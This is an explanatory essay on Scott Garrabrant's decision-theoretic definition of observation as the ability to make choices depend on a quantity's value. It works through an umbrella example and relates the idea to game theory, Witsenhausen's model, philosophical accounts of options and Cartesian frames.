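# Whether observing a quantity means being able to make decisions that depend on its value

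## The claim and the ideas needed to state it

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed that an agent observes a quantity when it can make its choices depend on the quantity's value. This defines observation by the agent's options, so eyes, instruments and messages matter only through the options they provide. Theorists of rational choice usually start from observation instead, assuming that the agent receives some input and then working out what the agent should do with it. The proposal belongs to decision theory and the philosophy of agency, and it competes with older ideas that observing is a kind of perceiving or the receipt of information.

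A woman is about to leave home for the day and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. Her shutters are down and thick enough to keep out the sound of rain, and she has heard no forecast. On another morning everything is the same except that the shutters are up and she can see the street. Suppose the weather at breakfast lasts all day, so that one look tells her whether she will need the umbrella. What does she gain from having the shutters up?

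### What the window adds

The most natural answer is that she gains the experience of seeing the rain. On this perceptual account, to observe something is to perceive it, by the senses or with instruments. Many philosophers of science have started from the idea that people observe only what they can look at, listen to or touch, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) traces the problems that instruments raise for this idea. Nearly everyone allows that an astronomer observes Jupiter's moons through a telescope. Bas van Fraassen also counted the moons as observable, but because an astronaut close by could see them unaided, and he excluded anything microscopic. Many others hesitate to say that a physicist observes a charged particle when she looks at a photograph of its track. Dudley Shapere, by contrast, defended calling the detection of neutrinos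 from inside the sun direct observation in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982), a usage that drops the ordinary link between observing and perceiving. On a strict version of the perceptual account, a woman who read a barometer behind closed shutters would observe the needle and only infer the rain.

On the informational account, what came in through the window was a signal. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave the idea of a signal carrying information an exact form. Let *r* be the signal and *k* whatever the receiver already knows. Then *r* carries the information that a thing *s* is *F* when

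P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

For Dretske, a gas gauge carries the information that some gas is left only if its reading leaves no chance that the tank is empty. The reading must also depend lawfully on what it measures. A thermometer carries information about the room it is in but none about another room that happens to be equally warm, because it would have read the same had the other room been colder. Light from a wet street depends lawfully on the rain, but nothing that reaches the woman behind closed shutters does. Information in this sense exists whether or not anybody uses it, so merely receiving it seems too little to count as observing. Dretske also required more than receipt. He held that perception is a process that codes the incoming information, and that knowledge is a belief the information produces.

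On the decision-theoretic account, which is Garrabrant's kind of answer, the woman observes the weather if she can make her choice depend on it. Neither her experience nor the light is part of the account. With the shutters down, she can take the umbrella or leave it, whatever the weather. Raising them also lets her take it only if it rains, or only if it is dry. Taking it only on dry days is foolish, but it counts because the account concerns what she is able to do. A neighbour who called out the weather through the door would give her the same two extra options, and so would also let her observe the weather.

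On an ordinary morning, the light arrives, she sees the rain, and she can act on it, so nobody needs to choose between these answers. The accounts disagree only when one of these things happens without the others.

### Worlds, events and policies

The decision-theoretic account needs a little vocabulary, all of which the umbrella supplies.

A world is one complete way things could turn out, at a chosen level of detail. Here there are four: she has the umbrella and it rains, she has it and it is dry, she lacks it and it rains, and she lacks it and it is dry. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) describes a set of worlds that distinguishes Amy having a sandwich for lunch from Amy having spaghetti, but does not specify the colour of her socks. A finer set would split the sandwich world into one with red socks and one with yellow. Four worlds are enough for the umbrella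 example if the umbrella's colour doesn't matter.

An event is a set of worlds. "It rains" is the set of the two rainy worlds, whether or not she has the umbrella. A partition divides all the worlds into non-overlapping parts, one for each value of some quantity. If the weather can only be wet or dry, it gives a partition with two parts. If the quantity were the amount of rain, with the values none, light and heavy, the partition would have three parts and the worlds would need to be described in more detail. Whether she has the umbrella also divides the worlds in two, but that is up to her, unlike the weather. Decision theorists commonly build this difference into their tables. In Johanna Thoma's introductory example, about whether to live on a boat, the rows are the agent's actions and the columns are conditions outside the agent's control, such as whether the boat is seaworthy.

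A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each circumstance. The umbrella is a stock example here too. In Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter *Sequential Decisions*, "always bring the umbrella" is one policy and "bring it only if the forecast is rainy" is another. Somebody with two actions and two kinds of weather to respond to has four policies in all:

- take the umbrella whatever the weather;
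- leave it whatever the weather;
- take it if it rains and leave it if it is dry;
- take it if it is dry and leave it if it rains.

Closing the shutters removes the last two policies. In general, if there are *m* actions and the quantity has *n* values, there are *mⁿ* policies, and only *m* of them ignore the quantity. With two actions and three levels of rain, there are eight policies, and an agent who cannot see out can follow only two of them.

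Suppose it is raining and, behind the shutters, she takes the umbrella on a hunch. She ends up in the same world as if she had looked out and decided sensibly, so that morning alone doesn't distinguish the two cases. But had it been dry, she would still have carried the umbrella on her hunch, whereas she would have left it at home if she had looked out. On this account, then, whether she observes the rain depends on several possible worlds together and can't be determined from the actual one alone.

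A conditional policy combines two others, so that the agent follows policy *a* if the event holds and policy *b* otherwise. If *a* is "always take it", *b* is "always leave it" and the event is rain, the conditional policy is "take it only if it rains". Swapping *a* and *b* gives "take it only if it is dry". Combining any two of the four policies in this way always gives one of the four. For instance, following "take it only if it is dry" when it rains and "always take it" when it is dry amounts to "take it only if it is dry". When the shutters are closed, only "always take it" and "always leave it" remain, and combining them can give a policy she cannot carry out. Garrabrant's 2018 definition is based on the agent's policies being closed under conditionals on the thing known, as the full set of four is here.

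Every such combination has to be available, including the pointless ones. Rohin Shah (2020), in the *Alignment Newsletter*, called the test very black-or-white because an agent that lacks even one conditional policy does not observe the event. Garrabrant meant his theory to describe what agents can do, and he left it to others to add what agents want and what it would be rational for them to pick. An agent that can carry out the sensible policy but not the silly one therefore fails the test, though this may seem harsh.

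### Where the claim comes from

The idea first appeared as a claim about knowledge. In *Knowledge is Freedom*, a 2018 post on the forum LessWrong, Garrabrant defined knowing a fact in terms of the policies available to the agent. He offered the definition tentatively, under the label "Type Error". He returned to the idea in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), the first in a sequence of twelve posts, now using the word "observe". A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the agent's options, whose columns are possible environments, and whose entries are the resulting worlds. His 2021 paper with Herrmann and Lopez-Wild presents part of the same theory to philosophers but leaves out observation.

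Shah wrote in his newsletter that to observe P "is to be able to change your decisions based on the ...". He used a neural network to connect this definition with the everyday idea of an input. Whoever sets the network's parameters chooses which computation it performs, and that computation can depend on the inputs in any way. If we think of the network as making this choice itself, its inputs are exactly the things its behaviour can freely depend on.

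Garrabrant's motive was dissatisfaction with models that build in the agent's input. In Poole and Mackworth's network for the umbrella problem, an arrow into the decision stands for information available when the agent decides. Their agent gets the forecast but not the weather because they set the problem up that way. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, also builds in the input. At each step the agent sends out an action, the environment sends back an observation and a reward, and the agent's next action is a function of the whole history of these exchanges.

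*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that modelling an agent with fixed input and output channels suits only agents like Alexei, who plays a video game. He learns about the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so his inputs are clear. Emmy is "playing real life". She is made of the same stuff as her surroundings and sits inside them, and they may even contain copies of her, in which case it is unclear where she stops. Such an agent has no well-defined input and output channels. Emmy's input could be the rain, the light at the window, or the activity of her retina, and anyone who builds a channel into the model has to pick one before starting. Garrabrant raised a similar doubt about outputs, asking whether his own output is the way he moves his mouth or the words he says.

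Garrabrant's remedy, in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, was to start from the agent's freedom to choose among options, the way those options correspond to histories of the world, and a decision about which histories to treat as the same. He aimed to derive control, observation and time from these. He compared the project to a problem about games. One can write a game as a table of strategies and outcomes, or as a tree that shows who moves when and what each player knows at that point. Converting a tree to a table is routine, and Garrabrant wanted to know how much of the tree one can recover from the table. He also hoped that derived notions would handle approximate and borderline cases better than built-in ones do.

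Garrabrant also had a more general reason. When a reader of *Knowledge is Freedom* asked why knowledge should be put in terms of decision theory, he replied that decision theory must come before the theory of belief, or at least alongside it. He gave the example of a world in which you can do magic if and only if you believe you can, where you ought to believe it for practical reasons. The reader objected that if states of mind can be rewarded or punished directly, then using any decision theory can be punished too, so the example favours no theory. That seems a fair reply to the example. Garrabrant then made a better argument, that a thinker with limited time has to decide what to think about, so decisions shape beliefs even without magic. The reader accepted this. It is a good reason to study decision theory and belief together, but a much weaker reason to define knowledge or observation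 in terms of options.

The approach depends on which policies the agent *could* carry out. In the original post, Garrabrant admitted that he did not know what this "could" means, and found it annoying to have tied knowledge to something as confusing as free will. Shah concluded that one cannot apply the framework directly to deterministic physical laws; it describes a situation from the point of view of someone making a choice. The approach thus replaces an unexplained input channel with an unexplained freedom to choose, and whether that is progress depends on how much one can derive from this freedom.

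### Evidence, requirement or definition

The slogan can mean things of very different strength, and an objection that is fatal to it on one reading may leave another untouched.

On the most modest reading, the claim is that decisions that depend on a quantity's value are evidence that the person making them observes it. If the woman carries her umbrella on wet days and leaves it behind on dry ones, week after week, that is a good reason to think she has some way of telling the weather before she goes out. Someone who holds the perceptual or the informational account can accept this. The pattern is still evidence even though it is fallible, since a run of lucky guesses would look the same.

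A stronger claim is that being able to make decisions that depend on a quantity is necessary for observing it, so someone who cannot make her choices depend on the rain does not observe the rain. Suppose a woman decides each night whether to carry an umbrella the next day and, because of a compulsion, can never change the plan in the morning. She looks out and sees that it is pouring. On the perceptual account, she observes the rain. If the ability is necessary, she does not, at least where the umbrella is concerned. A defender of the claim will probably want to add that she can still act on the rain in other ways, if only by remarking on it.

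The strongest claim is that observing *consists in* having such choices. This makes the ability sufficient as well as necessary, so the difficult cases are now those in which someone has the choices but does not seem to observe anything. Suppose the shutters are down and a friend in the street has the umbrella, with instructions to hand it over at the door only if it is raining. The woman could have given him any of the four policies as instructions, so she has every option that the window would have given her, though she has seen and heard nothing. Someone who holds the strongest view must say either that she observes the rain or that the observer is the woman and her friend taken as a single agent. Garrabrant's frames allow the second answer, because they leave open where to draw the line around an agent.

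Garrabrant's wording shifts between these strengths. His 2018 post defines knowing something as having one's policies closed in the right way. By 2020 he was calling observables the analogue of inputs, and the closest thing to an input in a theory that starts from choices. As a stipulation within such a theory, the definition can only be more or less useful. It can be false if it is meant to describe what people have always meant by observing, and the compulsive planner and the friend at the door are the kind of case that would show this.

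## From information to policies, and from policies to information

Explanations usually go from information to choices. For example, *Making Use of Observations* (LaValle, 2020), part of a textbook on planning, describes a robot that can check a sensor just before it picks an action. The reading carries information about something that may already be fixed, such as the temperature in Bangkok. Game theorists, probability theorists and control theorists have each formalized this order, and their versions are compatible enough that one can also derive the information from the choices.

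### Information first

In 1953 the mathematician Harold Kuhn described games as trees, in which each branching point is a move by a player or by chance. In the umbrella case, chance moves first and picks the weather, and the woman then chooses at one of two points. With the shutters closed, she cannot tell which of the two she has reached. Kuhn grouped a player's points into information sets, where two points share a set if the player cannot tell them apart. A strategy picks one move for each information set, and the player makes that move at every point in the set. Closing the shutters puts the wet point and the dry point into one set, so "take it only if it rains" is no longer a strategy.

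Probability theorists express the same restriction with functions. Let *X* be what the woman sees and *Y* what she does, both of which vary with the circumstances. *Y* depends on *X* alone, or is "measurable with respect to *X*", if for each action the value of *X* determines whether she takes it. By the Doob–Dynkin lemma, there is then a function *f* such that *Y* = *f*(*X*). The proof is short when there are finitely many circumstances. She must take the same action in any two circumstances that have the same *X*, because otherwise *X* would not determine her action, so *f*(*x*) can be defined as what she does when *X* = *x*. (With infinitely many circumstances, the lemma needs some technical conditions on the set of actions.) Requiring that her choices not vary where *X* does not is therefore equivalent to requiring that they follow a rule that takes *X* as its input.

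Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, went further in 1971 and dropped the tree. His model has a set of states of nature and a number of agents, each with a set of actions. A configuration lists one state of nature and one action for every agent. Each agent also has an information field, which is a collection of events that is closed under "not" and "or": an agent with information about whether it is wet and whether it is windy also has information about whether it is dry, and about whether it is either wet or windy. A strategy *λ* assigns an action to every configuration *h*, on the condition that

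{*h* : *λ*(*h*) = *u*} belongs to the agent's information field, for every action *u*.

When everything is finite, an information field amounts to a partition of the configurations. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2020) adapts an earlier result that *λ* meets the condition exactly when it is constant on each part. This is the same as Kuhn's requirement and is, in effect, the finite case of the Doob–Dynkin lemma. Kuhn's tree fixes the order of moves before the information sets are specified, whereas in Witsenhausen's model one can often infer the order from the information. For example, if Alice's field distinguishes Bob's going left from his going right, and Bob's field distinguishes nothing, then Bob must act before Alice. Witsenhausen still took the information itself as given.

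Suppose the wind matters to the woman as well as the rain. There are now four circumstances, and with two actions there are 2⁴ = 16 policies. Her window looks onto a sheltered yard, so she can see whether the ground is wet but can't tell whether it is windy. Her information therefore partitions the four circumstances into two parts. Heymann and colleagues show that strategies correspond one-to-one to ways of assigning a single action to each part, so the restriction leaves her 2² = 4 of the 16 policies.

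| Policy | Wet and windy | Wet and calm | Dry and windy | Dry and calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take | take | take |
| Never take it | leave | leave | leave | leave |
| Take it only if wet | take | take | leave | leave |
| Take it only if dry | leave | leave | take | take |

The other twelve all treat a windy morning differently from a calm one with the same rain. They include what is probably the best of the sixteen policies, which is to take the umbrella only if it is wet and calm, since a strong wind would turn it inside out.

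### Policies first

Garrabrant's 2018 definition starts from the table and leaves the window out. Let *E* be the set of circumstances and *A* the set of actions, so that a policy is a function from *E* to *A*. Let *P* be the set of policies that the agent could carry out. A fact is a function *φ* that gives each circumstance a value, such as "wet" or "dry". Now assign to each value *f* of the fact some policy *c*(*f*) from *P*. These combine into one conditional policy, which in circumstance *e* does

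*p*(*e*) = *c*(*φ*(*e*))(*e*).

A conditional policy is built by choosing a member of *P* for each value the fact can take. In *e*, it does whatever the policy chosen for the fact's value in *e* does. The agent knows the fact if every conditional policy built this way is itself in *P*.

There are sixteen ways to pick one row of the table to follow in wet weather and one to follow in dry weather. Each combination gives one of the four rows again, so she knows whether it is wet. She does not know whether it is windy, because following "always take it" when windy and "never take it" when calm gives take, leave, take, leave, which is not in the table.

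Someone who had never heard of the window could work out what it shows from the table alone. The first two columns are identical, and so are the last two, but the first and third differ. Grouping the circumstances with identical columns recovers the partition into wet and dry. The closure test gives the same answer. Of the fifteen ways to partition four circumstances, her policies are closed under conditionals on only two: wet against dry, and the trivial partition that has everything in one part.

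This works in general. Suppose *P* consists of all policies constant on the parts of some partition, and there are at least two actions. If a fact never varies within a part, any conditional on it is also constant on each part, so the agent knows the fact. If a fact does vary within some part, pick one of its values in that part. The policy "take one action if the fact has this value, and another otherwise" then acts in two ways within a single part, so it is not in *P*. The finest fact the agent knows is therefore the original partition.

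Game theorists had already studied the connection between what players can do and what they know. In games where players lack some information, giving a player more of it gives that player more strategies. *Ability and knowledge* (Gossner, 2010) proves a converse. If two games are written as plain tables of strategies, and certain players have more strategies in the second than in the first, then there are two games of incomplete information that reduce to those tables, and the same players are better informed in the second. This supports Garrabrant's idea that information can be treated as a kind of ability, but it also shows that the connection is loose. A player can gain strategies by learning to swim or by looking out of a window, and Gossner's theorem allows a modeller to redescribe either gain as information. Garrabrant's test is more specific, because one first names a fact and then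 asks about policies that depend on it.

Starting from policies is also more general than starting from a partition. Sixteen policies can form 2¹⁶ = 65,536 sets, of which 16,384 contain both "always take it" and "never take it". Only fifteen of these come from a partition of the four circumstances. Some of the rest are only of mathematical interest, but others describe agents who partly know something.

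If *P* contains only one policy, every conditional combines that policy with itself, so an agent with no choices, such as a stone, counts as knowing every fact. Garrabrant noticed this and called it weird. A reader of the post suggested also requiring that, for any two values of the fact, the agent have a policy that acts differently in some pair of circumstances with those values. That rules out the stone, which does the same thing everywhere, but not a pine cone, which can only close when it is wet and open when it is dry. Requiring the agent to have the constant policies rules out both, since the pine cone cannot stay open in the rain. Garrabrant assumed this in his own examples, and it seems the better fix for an account that is about choice.

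### An agent's own action

When an agent is part of the world it acts in, the circumstances include what it does. Garrabrant argued that such an agent does not know its own action if it has at least two available actions, *a* and *b*, and can follow both "always *a*" and "always *b*".

Suppose the agent did know its action. Its policies would then be closed under conditionals on that action, so it could combine "always *b*" and "always *a*" into the policy "take *b* if I take *a*, otherwise take *a*". If the agent takes *a*, this policy requires *b*. If it takes *b* or any third action, the policy requires *a*. The agent therefore cannot follow the policy whatever it does, so its policies are not closed under conditionals on its own action, and by the definition it does not know that action.

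Witsenhausen had reached nearly the same result from the other direction. The definition of his model alone allows an agent's information field to cover the agent's own action. But he wanted every combination of strategies, together with a state of nature, to fit exactly one configuration, so that the strategies determine what happens. He pointed out, without proof, that no agent's information can then cover that agent's own action. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021) prove this in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, using the obliging policy, "take *a* if I take *a*, and *b* if I take *b*", instead of the contrary one. Both actions fit the obliging policy, so the strategies leave the outcome open. Heymann and colleagues also use a strategy like the contrary policy, which no action fits, to prove that if an agent switches strategy while everybody else keeps theirs,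 nothing the agent has information about changes. Garrabrant's later theorem about Cartesian frames, that no event is both observable and controllable (degenerate frames aside), is closely related.

The conclusion looks false as a claim about knowledge in the ordinary sense. A woman who has decided to take her umbrella normally knows that she will take it. Elizabeth Anscombe held that people know their intentional actions without observation, and Schwarz (2020) notes in *Objects of Choice* that in standard mathematical models of deliberation, an agent becomes certain of an option by deciding on it. Garrabrant answers that someone who knows what she will do has already decided. His definition agrees, but for a poor reason. Once she has decided, only one policy remains, so she vacuously knows everything, including her own action and the number of stars. The argument is more convincing about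 observation than about knowledge. It shows that a choice cannot be one of its own inputs, and the woman who knows she will take her umbrella does not use that knowledge to decide whether to take it.

### Knowing a fact in part

An agent that fails the closure test can still be better off than one that has only the constant policies. Garrabrant listed several ways this happens, using an abstract fact with four values. The example here is the weather, with its four combinations of rain and wind.

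The simplest kind of partial knowledge is knowing a coarser fact. The woman at her window knows whether it is wet but not the full weather, and the table above shows what she can do with that. She might also know a fact that is sometimes uninformative but never wrong. If her window mists up on some mornings, she can make her choice depend on whether she sees "wet", "dry" or "misted", and whenever she sees "wet" it is wet. Or she might know a fact that is merely correlated with the weather, such as whether her neighbour has gone out with an umbrella, when he occasionally misjudges the weather. If that is all she can see, she can follow the policy "take mine if he has his", which usually matches the rain, but she has no policy that matches it in every circumstance. By the definition, she knows whether her neighbour has his umbrella but not whether it is raining.

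Other cases involve two choices. Suppose she first picks a raincoat or a wool coat in a room with no window, then passes a window that shows her the full weather before she decides about the umbrella. An agent who saw everything from the start could choose any of four combinations of coat and umbrella in each of four circumstances, which makes 4⁴ = 256 policies. She has only 32, because for each of the two coats there are sixteen ways to make the umbrella depend on the weather. Joining two policies that start with the same coat always gives one of the 32, but joining a raincoat policy to a wool-coat policy can make the coat depend on weather she has not yet seen. So her policies are closed under conditionals on the weather as long as the policies agree about the coat. Garrabrant found this case particularly interesting because it uses a single fixed set of policies to describe an agent moving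 through time.

She may also have to give up an action to learn something. Suppose that only the raincoat hangs near a window, so she can learn the weather only by fetching the raincoat and giving up the wool coat. She has sixteen policies that begin with the raincoat, and these are closed under conditionals on the weather. She has only two that begin with the wool coat, one for taking the umbrella and one for leaving it.

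Garrabrant imagined an agent that has time to work out either of two bits of information before it acts, but not both. Suppose the woman can likewise check only one of two things, the yard for rain or a distant flag for wind, and decides only whether to take the umbrella. She can follow the four policies in the table, as well as "take it only if windy" and "take it only if calm". That makes six policies, two more than she had when she could see only the yard.

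Yet she no longer counts as knowing whether it is wet, because her six policies are not closed under conditionals on the rain. Two of the six are "take it only if calm" and "never take it". Following the first in wet weather and the second in dry weather gives "take it only if it is wet and calm", which is not among the six and would require both bits. The six are not closed under conditionals on the wind either. Adding policies removed her knowledge of the rain, and adding ten more, to make sixteen, would restore it.

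Somebody who knows whether it is wet and knows whether it is windy should also know the two together, and Garrabrant's closure test guarantees this. Suppose an agent's policies are closed under conditionals on the rain and under conditionals on the wind, and consider any four of them, one for each combination of rain and wind. A conditional on the wind joins the two policies for wet weather, another joins the two for dry weather, and a conditional on the rain joins the results. Each step gives a policy that the agent has, so it knows the full weather. A milder test, which required only conditionals that join constant policies, would not have this property. The woman can take the umbrella when it is wet and leave it when it is dry, or do the reverse, so she would pass the milder test for rain. She would also pass it for wind, but she would fail it for the two together.

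The same test gives a more natural verdict if checking the yard and checking the flag count as actions, so that learning a fact uses up an action. Take any two policies that begin with checking the yard. Following one if it is raining and the other if it is not is also a policy in that set. The woman then knows about the rain if she looks at the yard and about the wind if she looks at the flag, which is how most people would describe her. The drawback is that the modeller has to list the ways in which she can direct her attention.

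Some sets of policies hardly look like states of knowledge. If the woman at her window made a binding promise never to follow the policy of taking the umbrella only on dry days, she would have three policies instead of four and would no longer know whether it was wet. Garrabrant admitted that it is odd to lose knowledge by making a commitment, though he thought that ordinary commitments, of the form "if you do this, I will do that", do not have this effect. He also considered agents that can follow only continuous policies. A heater whose output has to change smoothly with the temperature can be always off or always on full, but it cannot jump from one to the other at exactly twenty degrees, so strictly it does not know whether the temperature is above twenty. Heymann and colleagues describe a milder restriction in a bargaining game. The responder sees exactly what share is on offer, but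 if the theorist wants to attach probabilities to outcomes, "accept if the share lies in the set *S*" is a strategy only for mathematically well-behaved sets *S*. They regard this as approximate perfect information.

### What an agent could do

Garrabrant left "could" unexplained, but its meaning determines *P*, and different readings lead to very different conclusions about what the woman knows. Suppose she is a deterministic system, and "could" means "could, given the exact state of her body and her surroundings". Then she has only one policy and vacuously knows everything. Suppose instead that she could carry out a policy whenever, in each circumstance, she is able to perform the action it prescribes. She is able to take the umbrella on a wet morning and to leave it on a dry one, whether or not she can see out. So she could follow "take it only if wet" and, for the same reason, each of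 the sixteen policies. She again knows everything, even with the shutters closed.

To avoid this second result, one has to ask whether she could carry out the policy as a whole. The obvious reason she couldn't when the shutters are closed is that she doesn't know whether it is raining. Kuhn and Witsenhausen could give this reason because they started from information, but Garrabrant wanted to define knowledge by the policies, so giving it would make his definition circular.

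Policies can also be consistent with one another and still be impossible to carry out. Heymann and colleagues illustrate this with three people sitting at a round table with their eyes closed. Each must stretch out either the left hand to the left or the right hand to the right. When two hands meet, the third person hears a clap, and each person's strategy may depend on whether he or she hears one. Every combination of strategies has exactly one outcome that fits it, but the game cannot start, because somebody would have to move before hearing whether the other two hands had met. Witsenhausen excluded such cases with a separate condition, which requires an order of moves in which each agent's information depends only on what earlier agents did.

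Garrabrant's reply was partly that the difficulty is unavoidable. He suspected that people have trouble understanding how an agent inside the world can model that world because they try to understand modelling separately from decision, when the two are closely connected. If so, we should expect a definition of knowledge to run into something like free will. He also hinted that what an agent "could" do may be connected with its uncertainty about what it will do, since by the own-action argument an agent that could take several actions does not know which one it takes. The discussion under the post produced a more definite proposal, that an agent could do whatever some underlying process of proof has not ruled out.

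Philosophers have explored the same thought. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* discusses accounts that use people's ordinary beliefs to explain why they seem to be free, and notes that some of these accounts imply conditions on which options a deliberating agent has. The thought avoids the circle if we start from proof or belief and derive the policies from it. But it seems to give the wrong result for observation. Suppose what the woman takes for a window is a screen playing a recording of last week's weather, and she has no reason to doubt it. Nothing she believes or can prove rules out her taking the umbrella only when it rains, so on this reading she could do so. The definition then implies that she knows whether it is raining, though she plainly does not.

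Decision theorists have mostly taken the list of options as given, so they offer few accounts of "could" to borrow. *Options as mentalia* (2026) describes philosophical work on where options come from as scarce. Schwarz, who gives one of the fuller treatments, first sets aside senses of "can" that do not matter for decisions, including the one in which determinism would mean that nobody can do anything except what they actually do. Somebody who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she thinks or wants, whereas a hiker at a fork will go left or right depending on her beliefs and desires and how she combines them. In Schwarz's account, a decision is available to an agent if some possible variation in her beliefs and desires would lead her to make it, and she can do a thing if some available decision would result in her doing it. This answers the first half of the worry, because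 a deterministic agent, even a robot whose every move an engineer could predict, can have many options in this sense.

Schwarz also distinguishes what an agent can do from the options she should weigh when deliberating. Suppose you find a blueberry that, for all you know, is a poisonous tutsan berry. You can eat a blueberry, in the sense that if you decided to eat the berry, you would eat a blueberry. But if you weighed "eat a blueberry" as an option, you would ignore the risk of poison. One of his examples has the same structure as the umbrella problem. You have two berries in front of you, one of each kind, and cannot tell which is which. You are certain that one of your two possible decisions would lead you to eat the blueberry, but deciding alone could not make you certain that you were about to eat it. Likewise, the woman behind her shutters is certain that one of her two decisions would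 suit the weather, but neither decision can make her certain that she has made that one.

This suggests that an option is something the agent could become certain of through deciding. Schwarz doubts that this condition is right as it stands, because certainty is so rare. Someone who decides to raise an arm should still allow a small chance that the muscles have stopped working. To avoid this kind of uncertainty, Brian Hedden turned to mental acts. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) argued that theories of rational choice should evaluate decisions rather than outward actions, and identified a person's options with the decisions she is able to make at the time. His example of Jane the hiker, which Schwarz quotes, shows the appeal of this view. Jane is able to ford a raging creek, and fording it would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it is not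 true that she ought to ford it.

These proposals are about what it is rational for a person to do, and they seem ill suited to determining what she observes. Schwarz reports that Hedden considered a view on which a person can decide to do something as long as she does not believe she would fail. The woman with the recording does not believe she would fail, so on that view she can decide to take the umbrella only if it rains. If options are decisions, she has every option a real window would give her. If an option instead has to be something she could become certain of by deciding, a woman with a real window who half suspects it is a recording would lack the option of taking the umbrella only if it rains, even though she could in fact match her umbrella to the rain every day. Both views make a woman's options depend on what she thinks about the window, but whether she observes the rain depends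 on the window itself.

*Options must be external* (2020) also argues that options cannot depend only on a person's mental states, even for Hedden's own purposes. Hedden wanted people to be able to carry out each of their options, and he wanted the options to depend only on their mental states. The paper tests these two demands against Harry Frankfurt's cases, in which an unnoticed meddler stands ready to stop a person from deciding as she otherwise might. Somebody in exactly your state of mind could have such a meddler nearby. If options depend only on state of mind, you have no more of them than that person does, and so, it concludes, nobody ever has any options. The paper keeps the demand that people be able to carry out their options and drops the demand that options depend only on mental states.

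Schwarz's first sense of "can", which depends on what a decision would in fact bring about, suits Garrabrant's definition best. In this sense, a policy is available if a single decision would lead the agent to do what the policy prescribes in every one of the circumstances. When the shutters are closed, the woman can decide to take the umbrella, leave it, or toss a coin, but none of these decisions would lead her to take it when the ground is wet and leave it when the ground is dry. When the shutters are up, deciding to look and to take the umbrella only if the ground is wet would have that result. With the recording, no decision would have that result, whatever she believes.

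This also removes the circularity, since her lack of the policy can be explained without mentioning what she knows. She lacks it because nothing between her decision and her leaving the house varies with the rain. This explanation reintroduces a signal, which Garrabrant had hoped to avoid, but the signal need not reach her. It could go to the friend in the street who holds her umbrella.

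## Observable events in a Cartesian frame

Garrabrant's 2018 definition, in which a policy assigns an *action* to each circumstance, is hard to apply to the example of the friend in the street, because one must first decide whether the woman's action is giving the instructions or having the umbrella. The Cartesian frames that Garrabrant introduced in 2020 don't require a list of actions. A frame specifies only which options an agent has and how the world would turn out under each of them.

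A Cartesian frame over a set of worlds *W* is a triple (*A*, *E*, ·), where *A* is the set of the agent's options, *E* is the set of possible environments, and · is a function that takes an option *a* and an environment *e* and returns a world, *a* · *e*. When *A* and *E* are finite, we can draw the frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each environment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe it as a generalized decision matrix. Mathematicians had already studied the same objects under the name Chu spaces.

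The umbrella is also the running example in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. Write UR for the world in which the woman has her umbrella and it rains, UD for the one in which she has it and it is dry, and NR and ND for the two in which she has no umbrella. With the shutters closed, her frame is:

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | UR | UD |
| Leave it | NR | ND |

With the shutters open, it has two more rows:

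| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take it | UR | UD |
| Leave it | NR | ND |
| Take it only if it rains | UR | ND |
| Take it only if it is dry | NR | UD |

Garrabrant points out that the last two rows of the larger table could serve as her basic options just as well as the first two, since either pair can be built from the other. If her basic options are to match her umbrella to the weather or to go against it, then "take it" is the conditional policy "match the weather if it rains, and go against it if it is dry". The frame treats all four rows alike, so we don't have to decide which options are basic.

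The table also omits any detail not included in the worlds. If she could carry the umbrella in either hand, and the worlds did not include which hand she used, the table would have two identical rows for taking it. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, proves that deleting duplicate rows and columns changes neither what an agent controls nor what it observes.

### Controllable and observable events

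An agent can ensure an event if at least one row lies entirely inside it, and can prevent an event if at least one row lies entirely outside it. An event is controllable if the agent can do both. For a frame *C*:

Ensure(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : there is an *a* ∈ *A* with *a* · *e* ∈ *S* for every *e* ∈ *E*}

Prevent(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : there is an *a* ∈ *A* with *a* · *e* ∉ *S* for every *e* ∈ *E*}

Ctrl(*C*) = Ensure(*C*) ∩ Prevent(*C*)

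With the shutters closed, the woman controls whether she has her umbrella, so {UR, UD} and {NR, ND} are controllable. She can prevent {UR}, the event in which she has the umbrella and it rains, by leaving the umbrella at home, but she cannot ensure it, because it may stay dry. Opening the shutters lets her control two more events, {UR, ND} and {NR, UD}, because she can now choose to have her umbrella only if it rains or only if it stays dry. Seeing the weather therefore gives her control over more events, although she still cannot control the weather itself.

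An event *S* is observable if, for any two options, the agent has a third that copies the first in *S* and the second outside it. Garrabrant writes if(*S*, *a*₀, *a*₁) for the set of options *a* such that, for every environment *e*,

If *a* · *e* ∈ *S*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*; otherwise, *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*.

The observable events are those for which this set always has a member:

Obs(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for all *a*₀, *a*₁ ∈ *A*, there is an *a* ∈ *A* with *a* ∈ if(*S*, *a*₀, *a*₁)}

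This is the 2018 closure test with two changes. First, one option now copies another if it leads to the same world, regardless of the movements involved. Second, *S* is a set of complete worlds, so it can describe the agent's actions as well as its surroundings. The condition therefore has to mention *a* · *e*, the world that the new option itself leads to.

Let *S* be the event that it rains, {UR, NR}. In the smaller table, an option that matches "take it" when it rains and "leave it" when it is dry would need a row with the entries UR and ND. No such row exists, so rain is not observable. The larger table has a row for every such combination, so rain is observable there.

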